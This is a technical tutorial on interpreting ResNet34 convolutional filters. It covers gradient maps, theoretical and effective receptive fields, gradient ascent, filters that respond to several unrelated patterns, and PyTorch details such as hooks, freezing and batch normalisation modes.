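Filters in a block's first convolution don't have this problem because no addition follows them directly. In the last block of layer2, their units have a theoretical receptive field of 163 pixels.

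### From one unit to the filter

A single gradient map belongs to one unit on one image, and a claim about the filter needs many. The usual approach is to collect the images on which the filter responds most strongly and look for what their gradient maps have in common. Fu did this for filters in AlexNet, ResNet18 and a third network, VGG16, with guided backpropagation. With plain gradients, the procedure for our filter would be:

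1. Run a large set of images through the network in evaluation mode. For each image, record the filter's highest value and the row and column where it occurs. Fu used 50,000 ImageNet images and kept only one position per image to save computation, which also prevents one photograph of a brick wall from filling the whole list.
2. Sort the images by this value and keep the top 100.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the unit at the recorded position.
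4. Cut the receptive field out of both the image and the gradient map. For a unit at row r and column c, this means pixel rows 8r − 89 to 8r + 89 and columns 8c − 89 to 8c + 89. Fill any part outside the image with a neutral colour.
5. Lay the 179×179 gradient maps on top of each other and average them.

The gradient should be computed on the full image, before cropping. If the network were run on a 179-pixel crop, no layer2 unit would be centred in it, because the crop's centre is at pixel 89 and the units' centres are at multiples of 8. The network would also pad its activation maps with zeros at the edges of the crop, where the full image had real values.

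Cropping centres every map on the chosen unit, so patterns at the same place relative to the unit reinforce each other. This includes the checkerboards that strides create. The strides up to this layer multiply to 8, and the crops' starting points differ by multiples of 8 pixels, so any checkerboard lines up exactly across crops and averaging over more images will not remove it.

The average also depends on whether we keep the signs. A signed average can show that the filter prefers light above dark, but only if the pattern is in nearly the same place each time. If stripes shift by half their period from one image to the next, they cancel. Averaging magnitudes avoids this cancellation but shows only where the filter is sensitive. Fu wanted to locate receptive fields, so he averaged the three colours for each image, took the absolute value and then averaged over the 100 images. To find what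 pattern the filter responds to, it is better to look at the individual signed maps as well.

The top images can be misleading on their own. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest image patches for filters in a network similar to AlexNet, next to a projection of each activation back to the pixels. For one filter in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the filter responded to grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have focused on the foreground objects. Their projection treats ReLUs differently from a plain gradient, so this isn't direct evidence for plain gradient maps, but it shows why such a map is useful.

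A tighter crop can also help when the receptive field is this large. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) estimates each pixel's contribution to the activation with a backward pass that distributes the activation over the inputs. It then smooths these estimates and cuts away the parts of the image where the smoothed values fall below 1% of their maximum. The remaining patches are much easier to compare because they leave out most of the unrelated scenery.

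### Changing the image to raise the activation

Kobayashi and Shouno used gradient ascent to compare a single unit with the mean of the map. In gradient ascent, we add a small multiple of the gradient to the image to raise the activation, rather than displaying the gradient. We then repeat this with the changed image.

Simonyan and colleagues used this to draw what the network had learned about a class. They also subtracted a penalty for large pixel values, because otherwise the image could raise the score simply by growing more extreme. For a filter with activation a, the quantity to maximise is

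a(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of all squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One step with step size η is then

I ← I + η(∂a/∂I − 2λI)

With no penalty, the first step from a photograph adds the photograph's gradient map to it. After that, some ReLUs switch on or off and the maximum in some pooling windows moves, so the gradient changes. Many steps can produce a clear pattern even if no single gradient map shows one.

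fchollet (2020), in *Visualizing what convnets learn*, a tutorial for the Keras library, applies gradient ascent to 64 filters of ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50. They come from the output of the last block in its second stage, so their place in the network is close to that of our filter. The code starts from nearly uniform grey with some noise and takes 30 steps. The activation is the mean of the filter's map without its two outermost rows and columns on each side, which avoids effects of the image border.

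From the results, fchollet concludes that image classifiers break down their inputs into textures. Maximising the mean may have contributed to this conclusion. The mean is highest when the pattern appears at every position, so even a filter that responds to a single curve would probably produce an image full of curves. Maximising one unit avoids this repetition.

The starting image also matters. Fu started from each of a filter's ten best image patches, then subtracted the original patch to leave only what the procedure had added. The activation is likely to be high from the start, but the result still depends on the photograph. Fu also warns that gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where no small change increases the activation even though a very different image would, and that deeper layers usually need more steps.

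Making the images easier to read can lower the activation they reach. A common technique is to shift the image by a few random pixels at every step, so that the pattern can't depend on exact positions. Longon found that large shifts often failed to produce a high value at the centre unit. He therefore used smaller shifts, or none, in the early blocks of ResNet18, and accepted that some images would be harder to interpret.

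Gradient ascent produces a pattern that activates the filter but may never occur in a photograph, whereas the gradient maps of the top images are computed from real photographs.

### Filters that respond to several unrelated things

Some filters respond strongly to patterns that have nothing obvious in common. Suppose a filter's activation is max(0, p) + max(0, q), where p measures how well the image matches a maze-like grid and q how well it matches fur. As with the filter that responded to both K and −K, the gradient on one image may show only one of the patterns. For example, if p = 2 and q = −1, the activation's gradient is the gradient of p alone.

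The average over the top 100 images mixes the two patterns. If 60 of the images contain grids and 40 contain fur, the average is a blend that matches no real image. If grids produce higher activations than fur, all 100 images may contain grids, and the response to fur goes unnoticed.

Gradient ascent has a similar weakness. If it starts from the image with p = 2 and q = −1, each step raises p, but q has no effect until it rises above zero, so the final image will probably contain only a grid. Starting from several different photographs makes finding both patterns more likely. When the activation is the mean of the whole map, different patterns could also develop in different parts of one image, much as Simonyan and colleagues' class images combined several aspects of a class.

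If the value comes from the block's output, the first thing to check is whether the patterns come from different sides of the addition. If they do, collecting top images separately for the shortcut and for the filter's normalised output will put the patterns in different sets, as it did for Longon's channels that responded to two sizes of one pattern.

Dreyer and colleagues developed a method for filters that have several patterns of their own. They assume that each pattern reaches the filter through different channels of the layer below. For each of the filter's top 100 images, they compute

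Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

where A is the filter's activation and Aᵢ is that of channel i in the layer below. This is the gradient times the value, as for pixels, but it needs only a short backward pass. Each image then has a list of numbers that shows which channels contributed to the activation, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the images into groups with similar lists. Averaging the gradient maps within each group, instead of over all 100 images, would keep the grids and the fur apart.

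They tested the method on the penultimate layer of ResNet34, ResNet50 and ResNet101. In ResNet50, it separated one filter's images into printed letters and orcas, and another's into lipstick and boars. They measured the separation with CLIP, another network that represents similar images by similar lists of numbers. In all three networks, the groups were more distinct than those from an earlier method that clusters images by the activations of the filter's own layer.

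Splitting the images made them more similar, but less so in ResNet34 than in ResNet101. This may mean that ResNet34's filters respond to fewer unrelated patterns, though Dreyer and colleagues leave a proper comparison to later work. Their results are for the end of the network, so we can't infer from them how common filters that respond to unrelated patterns are in layer2.

The number of groups is also a choice. Two groups were too few for a ResNet50 filter that seemed to have three patterns, and k-means will split a filter's images even if the filter has only one pattern. Images that look unrelated to a person may also share a pattern that the filter responds to. Another ResNet50 filter responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP placed in separate groups, but Dreyer and colleagues think the filter was probably responding to triangles in both.

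## A last-stage filter whose possible region is larger than the image

The filter is in the last convolution of ResNet34, which is the second convolution in layer4's last block. It has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights and produces a 7×7 activation map. Each unit in the map has a theoretical receptive field of 899×899 pixels, about 16 times the area of the 224×224 image, so we can no longer tell from the architecture which part of the image a unit responds to. The effective receptive field, which contains only the pixels with a noticeable effect, is smaller. We can estimate its size from the architecture or measure it by averaging input gradients over many images.

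### Where the architecture stops locating a unit

Layer2 ends with a theoretical receptive field of 179 pixels. The first convolution in layer3 raises this to 195 and the second to 227, the first value larger than the 224-pixel image width. Even then, only one of the 196 units in each map, at row 7 and column 7, can depend on the whole image. Its receptive field is centred on pixel 112 and reaches 113 pixels to each side. The neighbouring units have receptive fields of the same size, but these miss a strip along one edge of the image.

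By the ninth convolution of layer3, the square is 451 pixels wide, so even a corner unit can depend on every pixel in the image. In layer4, the square for the unit at row 0 and column 0 is centred on the image's top left pixel and extends 449 pixels to the right, twice as far as the image does. For every unit in our filter's map, 94% of the square lies outside the image.

In layer2, a nonzero gradient outside the unit's square was a sign of faulty code. That check doesn't work here, because the square covers the whole image. The centre of the square is still exact. The units are centred on multiples of 32, from pixel 0 to pixel 192, so a high value at row 1 and column 5 belongs to a unit centred on pixel row 32 and column 160. The middle unit, at row 3 and column 3, is centred on pixel 96 in both directions, about 16 pixels above and to the left of the middle of the image.

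### Why the gradient is strongest near the centre

Consider a stack of convolutions in one dimension, each three positions wide, with one channel, stride 1, no ReLUs and all weights equal to 1. We set the gradient to 1 at one output unit and go backwards. Each layer replaces every value with the sum of that value and its two neighbours:

- after one layer: 1, 1, 1
- after two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
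- after three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

Each number counts the routes from a pixel to the unit. After three layers, the middle pixel has seven routes, while the outermost pixel has only one, which has to move in the same direction at every layer.

The three-layer numbers add up to 27. If we divide by 27, they become the probabilities of a random walk, in which each layer is a step to the left, a step to the right or no step, with equal chances. The variances of independent steps add up, and a step through a kernel of width k has variance (k² − 1)/12, or 2/3 for a width of 3. After n layers, therefore:

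standard deviation = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

theoretical receptive field = 1 + n(k − 1)

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such steps roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In two dimensions, the same walk takes place along both the rows and the columns, so the gradient forms a round spot inside the square.

| Layers of width 3 | Theoretical field | Standard deviation | Ratio |
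|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 6% |
| 160 | 321 | 10.3 | 3% |

The spot's width grows with the square root of the depth. With four times as many layers, the square is about four times as wide but the spot is only twice as wide, so the spot fills a smaller share of the square.

The formula also shows why a few large kernels widen the spot more than many small ones. Fifteen kernels of width 3 and one kernel of width 31 both cover 31 pixels, but the fifteen small kernels add a variance of 10, while the large one adds 80.

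### What the derivation assumes

The weights don't have to be equal. If they are positive and the same in every layer, we can divide them by their sum and use them as the probabilities of the steps. Weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ give a variance of 1/2 per layer. Weights of ½, 0 and ½ give a variance of 1, the highest possible for a width of 3.

Trained kernels also contain negative weights, which can't be probabilities. A version of the argument works for independent random weights with zero mean and equal variance. Positive and negative values then cancel on average, so the expected gradient is zero at every pixel. But the gradient's variance spreads backwards in the same way as the route counts, so the Gaussian describes the typical squared gradient.

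For networks with ReLUs, the result also assumes that whether a ReLU is on doesn't depend on the weights or on the gradient that reaches it from later layers, which isn't true of a trained network. The result describes the overall shape after many layers, and single pixels can deviate from it, as they do in a checkerboard.

In simulations with random weights, the width of the spot grew in proportion to depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical field shrank in proportion to depth to the power of −0.43, close to the predicted −0.5. Adding ReLUs made the spot somewhat less Gaussian.

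### An estimate for ResNet34

In ResNet34, a step through a later layer covers more pixels because the jump is larger. A convolution therefore adds

jump² × (k² − 1)/12

to the variance, where the jump is the one at the convolution's input. We assume uniform positive kernels and treat max-pooling as an average over its window.

| Part | Calculation | Variance added | Standard deviation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
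| conv1 | 1² × 48/12 | 4 | 2.0 |
| maxpool | 2² × 8/12 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| layer1 | 6 × 4² × 8/12 | 64 | 8.4 |
| layer2 | (4² + 7 × 8²) × 8/12 | 309.3 | 19.5 |
| layer3 | (8² + 11 × 16²) × 8/12 | 1,920 | 48.0 |
| layer4 | (16² + 5 × 32²) × 8/12 | 3,584 | 76.7 |

The total variance is 5,884, so the standard deviation is about 77 pixels. Layer4 has 6 of the 33 convolutions but contributes 61% of the variance, because the formula squares the jump.

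This calculation ignores the shortcuts. A signal that takes a shortcut stays at the same position, so it adds no variance. If the shortcut and the convolutions carry equal weight in every block, each block contributes half as much, and the total variance falls to 2,945, which gives a standard deviation of about 54 pixels.

Both figures are idealisations, since ResNet34's kernels are neither uniform nor positive, but comparing them shows how much depends on the assumptions. For the middle unit, the furthest pixel is in the bottom right corner of the image. If we ignore the effect of padding, its derivative is 6% of the central pixel's at a standard deviation of 77 and 0.4% at 54.

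### Which routes carry the gradient

ResNet34's 16 blocks give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes, counted in the same way as for layer2. Their theoretical fields range from 11 to 899 pixels and average 455. Only 2,556 routes, or 3.9%, have a field narrower than the image.

These counts would describe the gradient only if all routes carried equal amounts of it. An experiment on a much deeper residual network, with 54 blocks and trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, suggests that they don't. To isolate one route during the backward pass, the experimenters sent the gradient only through the convolutions in a random set of blocks and only through the shortcut in all others. They measured how much gradient reached the input, and repeated this 1,000 times for each route length.

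The gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks whose convolutions it passed through. Long routes outnumber short ones, so the experimenters multiplied the gradient per route by the number of routes of that length. Over 95% of the routes go through the convolutions of 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the gradient came from the 0.45% that go through 5 to 17.

As a check, they trained the same kind of network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which left mostly short routes. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Long routes therefore seem unnecessary for training a network of that depth.

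We can't transfer the range of 5 to 17 blocks to ResNet34, which has only 16. Its blocks also apply a ReLU after the addition, which can block even the shortcut route. The blocks in the experiment had no ReLU there. If short routes dominate in ResNet34 as well, its effective receptive field should be smaller than the estimate of 77 pixels, but we need measurements to find out.

### Measurements on trained ResNets

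Training can enlarge the effective receptive field. In a 16-block ResNet trained on the CamVid dataset to label each part of a street scene, the effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels with random starting weights to almost 150 after training. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Another ResNet, with 17 blocks and no downsampling, classified the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy and had a theoretical field of 74×74 pixels. Its effective field also grew during training but still did not fill the image.

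The bird photograph test that revealed the checkerboards also provides measurements for ResNet34 with the pretrained torchvision weights. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the averaged gradient of layer4's middle position. The table compares the Gaussian's horizontal and vertical standard deviations with our two estimates, which we calculated the same way for each network. All values are in pixels.

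| Network | Theoretical field | Estimate without shortcuts | Estimate with equal weights | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 435 | 54 | 39 | 77 and 74 |
| ResNet34 | 899 | 77 | 54 | 96 and 97 |
| ResNet50 | 427 | 51 | 36 | 65 and 62 |
| ResNet101 | 971 | 74 | 53 | 60 and 61 |
| ResNet152 | 1,451 | 89 | 63 | 61 and 59 |

(The theoretical field of ResNet50 is 427 pixels here rather than 483 because torchvision applies some of the strides in different layers.)

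ResNet34's measured spot is the widest of the five, although two of the other networks have larger theoretical fields. It is also wider than any set of positive kernels could produce. Even if every kernel had all its weight at its outer edges, the spot's standard deviation would be only 94 pixels.

Negative weights may explain the difference. With random weights, the squared gradient should have a standard deviation of 77 pixels. The measurement averages unsquared gradients, and the square root of a Gaussian is a Gaussian √2 times as wide, so the unsquared gradient should have a standard deviation of about 108 pixels. With shortcuts of equal weight, it would be 77. The measured value lies between the two, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the range is wide and the Gaussian fitted ResNet34 worse than it fitted any of the other eight networks in the test.

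From ResNet50 to ResNet152, both estimates rise by more than 70%, but the measured size falls slightly. Long routes carrying little gradient would explain this, because the added blocks mostly create longer routes. The measurements do not test this explanation directly.

The learned weights matter too. The researchers trained the networks further on photographs of objects from 101 categories and measured again. ResNet34's standard deviations fell to 78 and 82 pixels, although its architecture had hardly changed. The second measurement also used different test images, which may explain part of the decrease.

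With a standard deviation of 97 pixels, the fitted Gaussian still has 18% of its peak value at the image corner furthest from the middle unit's centre. Even the effective receptive field therefore leaves out very little of a 224-pixel image, so it helps little in locating what our filter responds to.

### How the cut-off changes the size

A Gaussian never reaches zero, so we need a rule for where the effective receptive field ends. The rules in use give very different answers. For a spot with a standard deviation of 77 pixels, on an image large enough to contain it, they are:

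| Rule | Width in pixels |
|---|---|
| square that contains 20% of the total gradient | 91 |
| square that contains 50% | 161 |
| circle where the gradient is at least half its peak | 181 |
| circle with a radius of two standard deviations | 307 |
| circle where the gradient is at least 4.55% of its peak | 381 |
| square that contains 99% | 430 |

The simulations with random weights used the 4.55% rule, which was described as two standard deviations because 95.45% of a one-dimensional Gaussian lies within that distance. But the curve's height at two standard deviations is still 13.5% of its peak, and it falls to 4.55% only at about 2.5. The size given for those simulations was also the square root of the number of pixels inside the circle rather than its diameter, which would give 338 here instead of 381.

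We can also measure the spread without a cut-off by computing the standard deviation of the pixels' positions, weighted by the gradient's magnitude at each pixel. However, the size of the image limits the result. A completely even map on a 224-pixel image has a standard deviation of 65 pixels, so a spot that fades towards the edges will usually give less than that, even if it would be much wider on a larger image. A fitted Gaussian can have a standard deviation above 65 pixels because it extends beyond the image, but the result then depends on whether the spot really is Gaussian.

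Using larger images avoids some of this. To compare ResNets with networks that have kernels of up to 31×31, researchers enlarged 50 ImageNet photographs to 1024×1024 pixels, wide enough for ResNet101's theoretical receptive field. They then looked for the smallest central region that contained a given share of the gradient.

| Network | Area with 50% of the gradient | Side of a square with this area |
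|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 3.2% | 183 pixels |
| ResNet152 | 3.9% | 202 pixels |
| network with 31×31 kernels | 43.2% | 673 pixels |

As in the test on bird photographs, ResNet152's extra layers made little difference. The sizes do not match, however. A Gaussian with ResNet101's standard deviation of about 60 pixels would have half its total inside a square with a side of 127 pixels, not 183. One possible reason is that the researchers took the logarithm of the summed gradients before measuring the area, which reduces the gap between strong and weak pixels and so makes the weak outer pixels count for more. Enlarging the photographs also makes every object in them bigger, which may change what the network responds to.

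### How averaging changes the size

The gradient for one image is patchy, because the image decides which ReLUs are on. Averaging over many images produces a smoother spot, but the result depends on what happens to the signs first. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +2 on one image and −2 on another:

- The average of the signed values is 0.
- If we set negative values to zero on each image and then average, the result is 1.
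- The average of the magnitudes is 2.

Signed averages are therefore a poor measure of size. Setting negative values to zero after averaging doesn't help, because the cancellation has already happened.

Derivatives for different colours could also cancel in the measurement on bird photographs, because it averaged the three colours before removing negative values. The measurement on enlarged photographs avoided this by removing negative values from each colour separately. The earlier example of a pixel with derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 gives 0 with the first method and 0.5 with the second, so colour-opponent filters would contribute much less to the first measurement.

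Both measurements also combined all the filters of the last stage before computing the gradient. If one filter's value rises with a pixel and another's falls, their gradients partly cancel. The published size therefore describes the whole layer at one position. A single filter could have a smaller effective field, for example if it responds to a small detail such as an eye, or a larger one if it responds to a type of background.

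### Measuring the field of one filter

We can measure our filter's own effective receptive field by adapting the procedure from layer2. We shift the gradient maps of the filter's top images so that the units' centres coincide, then average the magnitudes.

Two corrections are necessary. Gradients can be much larger on some images than on others, so a few images could determine the average. We therefore first divide each map by its total.

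The second correction is for the edges of the image. A unit in column 6 is centred on pixel 192 and has only 31 image pixels to its right, while a unit in column 0 has 223. After the shift, only some of the maps have pixels far from the centre, so we have to divide the sum at each position by the number of maps that have a pixel there. Dividing by the total number of maps would make the average fade towards the outside even for a filter that is equally sensitive everywhere.

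The finished average shows how far from a unit's centre the filter is usually sensitive, but to find what it responds to in a particular photograph, we need the gradient map for that photograph. If the filter responds to dogs' faces, the face may be 80 pixels to the left of the unit's centre in one image and 60 pixels above it in another. Each gradient map could show a compact patch on the face, but the average over many images would be a broad spot around the centre.

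## The same filter when the network is only partly frozen

People often train part of a pretrained ResNet34 further on their own images, for example to sort plants or medical scans. Suppose we made gradient maps before this training for the layer2 filter with the 179-pixel receptive field, in the second convolution of the stage's last block. Whether the maps still describe the filter after training depends on which layers have changed. In PyTorch, it also depends on the batch normalisation statistics, which can change even when every weight is frozen.

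### Which updates change the map

A gradient map describes the function that computes one activation from the pixels. Every layer between the image and the filter is part of that function, so updating any of those layers changes the function, even if the filter's own weights stay the same.

Suppose a network has one input pixel p, a first layer h = max(0, u·p) and a second-layer unit a = max(0, 2h − 1). With u = 1 and p = 0.9, the unit's activation is 0.8 and its derivative with respect to p is 2. If training lowers u to 0.5, h falls to 0.45 and the second ReLU switches off, so the activation and the derivative both become zero even though the second layer's weight is still 2.

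Layers after the filter have no effect on it. For three filters at different depths, and with batch normalisation in evaluation mode, the consequences are:

| Part that training updates | conv1 filter | Filter in layer2's last block | Filter in layer4's last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc only | same map | same map | same map |
| layer4 and fc | same map | same map | new map |
| layer3, layer4 and fc | same map | same map | new map |
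| everything except conv1 | same map | new map | new map |
| everything | new map | new map | new map |

In the first row, everything before the classifier (the backbone) is frozen, which is the usual setup. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) shows how to do this with ResNet18 by freezing all parameters and then replacing the classifier with a new layer for ten classes. In ResNet34, the new layer would have 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters. Only these would change during training, so any gradient map computed beforehand would still be correct afterwards.

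Fine-tuning also updates the backbone, so it can change what a filter responds to. The narrower gradient spot that Kim and colleagues measured after training ResNet34 further may be an example. Filter 17 keeps its number during fine-tuning and may keep much of its behaviour, but we would have to compute new maps on the same photographs to find out. It is also a mistake to collect maps while the backbone is still training, because each map would come from a slightly different network and their average would not describe any one of those networks.

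Anyone who publishes a gradient map should therefore name the exact weight file. For torchvision's ResNet34 it is `resnet34-b627a593.pth`, and the characters after the hyphen come from a checksum of the file's contents. The label "default weights" is less reliable because the default can change. PyTorch offers two files for ResNet50, with ImageNet accuracies of 76.130% and 80.858%, and the second is now the default. ResNet34 has only one file so far, but code that requests `IMAGENET1K_V1` will keep loading the same weights if another is added.

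### Three settings that are easy to confuse

PyTorch has separate settings for freezing weights, fixing batch normalisation and switching off gradients.

| Setting | What it does | Effect on the input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| `model.requires_grad_(False)` | stops the computation of weight gradients | none |
| `model.eval()` | makes batch normalisation use its stored statistics | changes its values |
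| `torch.no_grad()` | stops PyTorch from recording operations | removes it |

Freezing prevents updates because an optimiser skips weights that have no gradient. It also saves memory, since a full set of weight gradients for ResNet34 takes 87 megabytes, at four bytes for each of its 21.8 million parameters. Freezing does not change the value of the input gradient.

According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the forward pass records an operation for later differentiation only if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. In an ordinary network, the weights meet this condition. Once we freeze them all, only the image can, so we have to mark it as requiring a gradient.

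Evaluation mode changes the layers that behave differently during training, which in ResNet34 are the 36 batch normalisation layers. It does not switch gradients off, and the same documentation describes it only because people mistake it for a way to do so. A new PyTorch network starts in training mode, and torchvision's loading function leaves it there.

Inside a `no_grad` block, PyTorch treats every input as if it required no gradient, even an image with `requires_grad=True`. This is useful for classifying images or finding a filter's top images, since neither needs a backward pass. The sample code in Hugging Face's *ResNet-34 v1.5* classifies a photograph inside such a block. Anyone who adapts it to compute gradient maps has to move the forward pass out of the block.

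### Code for one gradient map

The following code computes the input gradient for the unit at row 14 and column 14 of filter 17, counting from 0. `photo` is an image opened with the Python library PIL.

```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import resnet34, ResNet34_Weights

weights = ResNet34_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1
model = resnet34(weights=weights)
model.requires_grad_(False)      # freeze the weights
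model.eval()                     # use the stored statistics

saved = {}
def keep(module, inputs, output):
    saved["map"] = output.clone()

handle = model.layer2[3].bn2.register_forward_hook(keep)

image = weights.transforms()(photo).unsqueeze(0)
image.requires_grad_()           # the image needs a gradient

model(image)
activation = saved["map"][0, 17, 14, 14]
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(activation, image)
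handle.remove()
```

The function `keep` is a hook, which PyTorch runs whenever the chosen layer produces an output. Here the layer is the batch normalisation after the block's second convolution, so `keep` saves the filter's contribution to its channel before the block adds the shortcut. `grad` contains one derivative for each of the 150,528 preprocessed pixel values.

### Errors that leave no gradient

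If the image does not require a gradient and all weights are frozen, `backward()` raises an error because there are no gradients to compute. If the weights are not frozen, `backward()` succeeds, but it computes gradients only for the weights and leaves `image.grad` as `None`.

Trying to silence the error can hide its cause. In the forum thread *Gradient w.r.t. input image is None*, a user had marked the image correctly but had also called `requires_grad_()` on the network's output, which made the output look differentiable without connecting it to the image. Without that call, PyTorch reported that the output had no recorded history, because the user had switched gradients off for the whole program elsewhere in the code.

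A hook can also break the connection. In *Tensor has None grade despite being leaf node and requiring grad*, a user wanted to find an image that maximised a filter's map, but the hook copied the activation into a new tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers). The new tensor had the right numbers but no record of how the network had computed them, so no gradient reached the image. Calling `detach()` has the same effect.

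### A hook that returns the wrong activation

Saving the layer's output without copying it causes a different problem in ResNet34. After our hook runs, torchvision's code adds the shortcut to the output in place, and then an in-place ReLU overwrites the result, as with conv1. By the end of the forward pass, the saved tensor contains the block's final output.

The thread *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs* describes this in ResNet50, where a hook and torchvision's tool for reading layers gave very different values. This was partly because the user had attached the hook to a different layer. The fix was to move the hook to the right batch normalisation layer and have it save a copy with `output.detach().clone()`. That works for reading values, but `detach()` would remove the input gradient, so the code above uses `clone()` alone.

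This mistake is hard to notice because PyTorch keeps the gradient consistent with the overwritten value. When an operation changes a tensor in place, PyTorch also updates its record of which operation produced that tensor. The gradient map we label as the filter's is therefore a correct map for the block's output, including everything that came through the shortcut. One symptom is a saved activation map with no negative values, since batch normalisation normally produces some and the last ReLU removes them.

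Replacing the in-place ReLUs with ordinary ones protects the output of the first batch normalisation in each block, but the in-place addition still overwrites the output of the second.

In-place ReLUs can also stop guided backpropagation from running, because it needs a backward hook on every ReLU. In *Get RuntimeError when using `register_full_backward_hook`*, such a hook on VGG16 led to an error about an output being modified in place. For guided backpropagation, switching to ordinary ReLUs is the right remedy.

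### How training mode spreads the gradient

*Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents batch normalisation in evaluation mode as a diagonal matrix with entries γ/σ, so each output depends only on its own input. In training mode, each output depends on all the values in its channel through their mean and variance.

To see how, let x₁ to xₘ be all the values of one channel in the batch, with mean μ, and let σ be the square root of their variance plus the small constant ε. The normalised values are

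x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ

Raising xⱼ slightly changes x̂ᵢ in up to three ways. If i = j, it raises the numerator directly. It always raises the mean, at a rate of 1/m. It also changes σ, at a rate of x̂ⱼ/m. Putting these together gives

∂x̂ᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/σ)(δᵢⱼ − 1/m − x̂ᵢx̂ⱼ/m)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In evaluation mode, only the δᵢⱼ term exists. The other two appear because, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, the batch statistics take part in backpropagation. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) calls this crucial for training, but in a gradient map the extra terms are a distortion.

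The count m covers every position in every image, so it equals the batch size times the height and width of the map, as *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) sets out. For one image in layer2, that is 28 × 28 = 784. Suppose our unit has a normalised value of 3. Leaving out the common factor 1/σ, we get:

| Value that changes | Its normalised value | Derivative of our unit |
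|---|---|---|
| the unit itself | 3 | 1 − 10/784 = 0.987 |
| another position | 2 | −7/784 = −0.009 |
| another position | 0 | −1/784 = −0.001 |
| another position | −1 | 2/784 = 0.003 |

Each of the other 783 positions has only a tiny effect. But if the values in the map roughly follow a bell curve, the magnitudes of these derivatives add up to about 2.5, more than the unit's own 0.987. The receptive fields of these positions together cover the entire image, so the unit's gradient extends beyond its 179-pixel square, usually as a faint haze. The 15 earlier batch normalisation layers spread the gradient further.

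For a single image, the derivatives also add up to zero over all positions i. The mean of the normalised map is always zero, whatever the image. If we choose the mean of the filter's map before the ReLU as the scalar to differentiate, the gradient map will therefore be blank in training mode, apart from rounding errors.

Training mode also changes the scale. Suppose the filter's stored standard deviation is 0.6, but its values on a photograph of a clear sky have a standard deviation of only 0.06. Evaluation mode divides by 0.6, so the response stays weak. Training mode divides by 0.06, which makes this layer's contribution to the gradient ten times as large. A filter that barely responds to the sky can then seem as sensitive to it as to the pattern it responds to most strongly.

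Highly selective responses have the opposite problem, because the unit's derivative with respect to its own input is proportional to 1 − (1 + x̂ᵢ²)/m, which shrinks as the unit stands out more. At a normalised value of 10, this factor is 0.87. If one position has a high value and the other 783 are all equal, the normalised value is √783, or about 28, and the derivative is practically zero. In training mode, the map would then be almost blank even though the filter has singled out one spot in the image.

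Larger batches reduce the spread within one image. With 32 images, m is 25,088 and each of the extra terms is about 1/32 as large. But there are 32 times as many positions, most of them in the other 31 images, so those images now receive a gradient too. The map for a photograph then depends on which other photographs are in its batch.

We don't know how much this would change typical maps for ResNet34. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) offers indirect evidence from generative models, which estimate how likely an image is. Switching between training and evaluation mode changed these estimates much more for images unlike the training data than for images like it. If classifiers behave similarly, the mode matters most for images that differ from ImageNet's, such as medical scans.

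### Statistics that drift during the analysis

Training mode also alters the network permanently. At each forward pass, batch normalisation updates its stored mean and variance:

new stored value = 0.9 × old stored value + 0.1 × value from this batch

The factor 0.1 is PyTorch's default momentum. After n passes, the original value has a weight of 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% after one pass, 35% after ten and 1% after 44.

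Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.2 and a stored variance of 0.36, and we pass one photograph through the network ten times in training mode. On this photograph, the channel has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04. The stored mean rises to 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.72, and the stored variance falls to about 0.15. If we then switch to evaluation mode, the channel's gradient is multiplied by γ/0.39 instead of γ/0.6, an increase of more than 50%. The shifted mean can also switch ReLUs on or off, which changes the map's pattern as well as its contrast.

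Freezing the weights does not stop the batch normalisation layers from updating their running means and variances. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* stores these values as buffers, and `requires_grad_(False)` applies only to parameters. ResNet34 has 17,024 such values, two for each batch normalisation channel. `no_grad` doesn't prevent the updates either, because they depend only on whether the layer is in training mode. A search for top images among 50,000 photographs, in batches of 100, makes 500 forward passes. If we forget to call `model.eval()` first, practically nothing of the original statistics will remain.

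The drift can also affect a frozen backbone. Training loops commonly call `model.train()` at the start of each pass through the data, as PyTorch recommends. In a frozen ResNet34, this lets the statistics adapt to the new images even though all the weights stay fixed, so every filter's map changes. The simplest remedy is to keep the whole network in evaluation mode while training the new classifier, which is a single linear layer and works the same way in both modes.

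Some people may want the statistics to adapt, for example because their images are much darker than ImageNet's. For gradient maps, the adapted network counts as a new network and needs its own weight file. Switching back to evaluation mode stops the statistics from changing further, but we have to reload the original file to restore the old values.

### Why the same step is safer in Keras

Freezing works differently in Keras, another widely used library. According to Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, setting `trainable = False` on a batch normalization layer stops updates to its weights and statistics and also puts it in inference mode, Keras's name for evaluation mode. Freezing and inference mode are usually separate in Keras, but this layer is an exception. Freezing a whole network applies the setting to every layer inside it.

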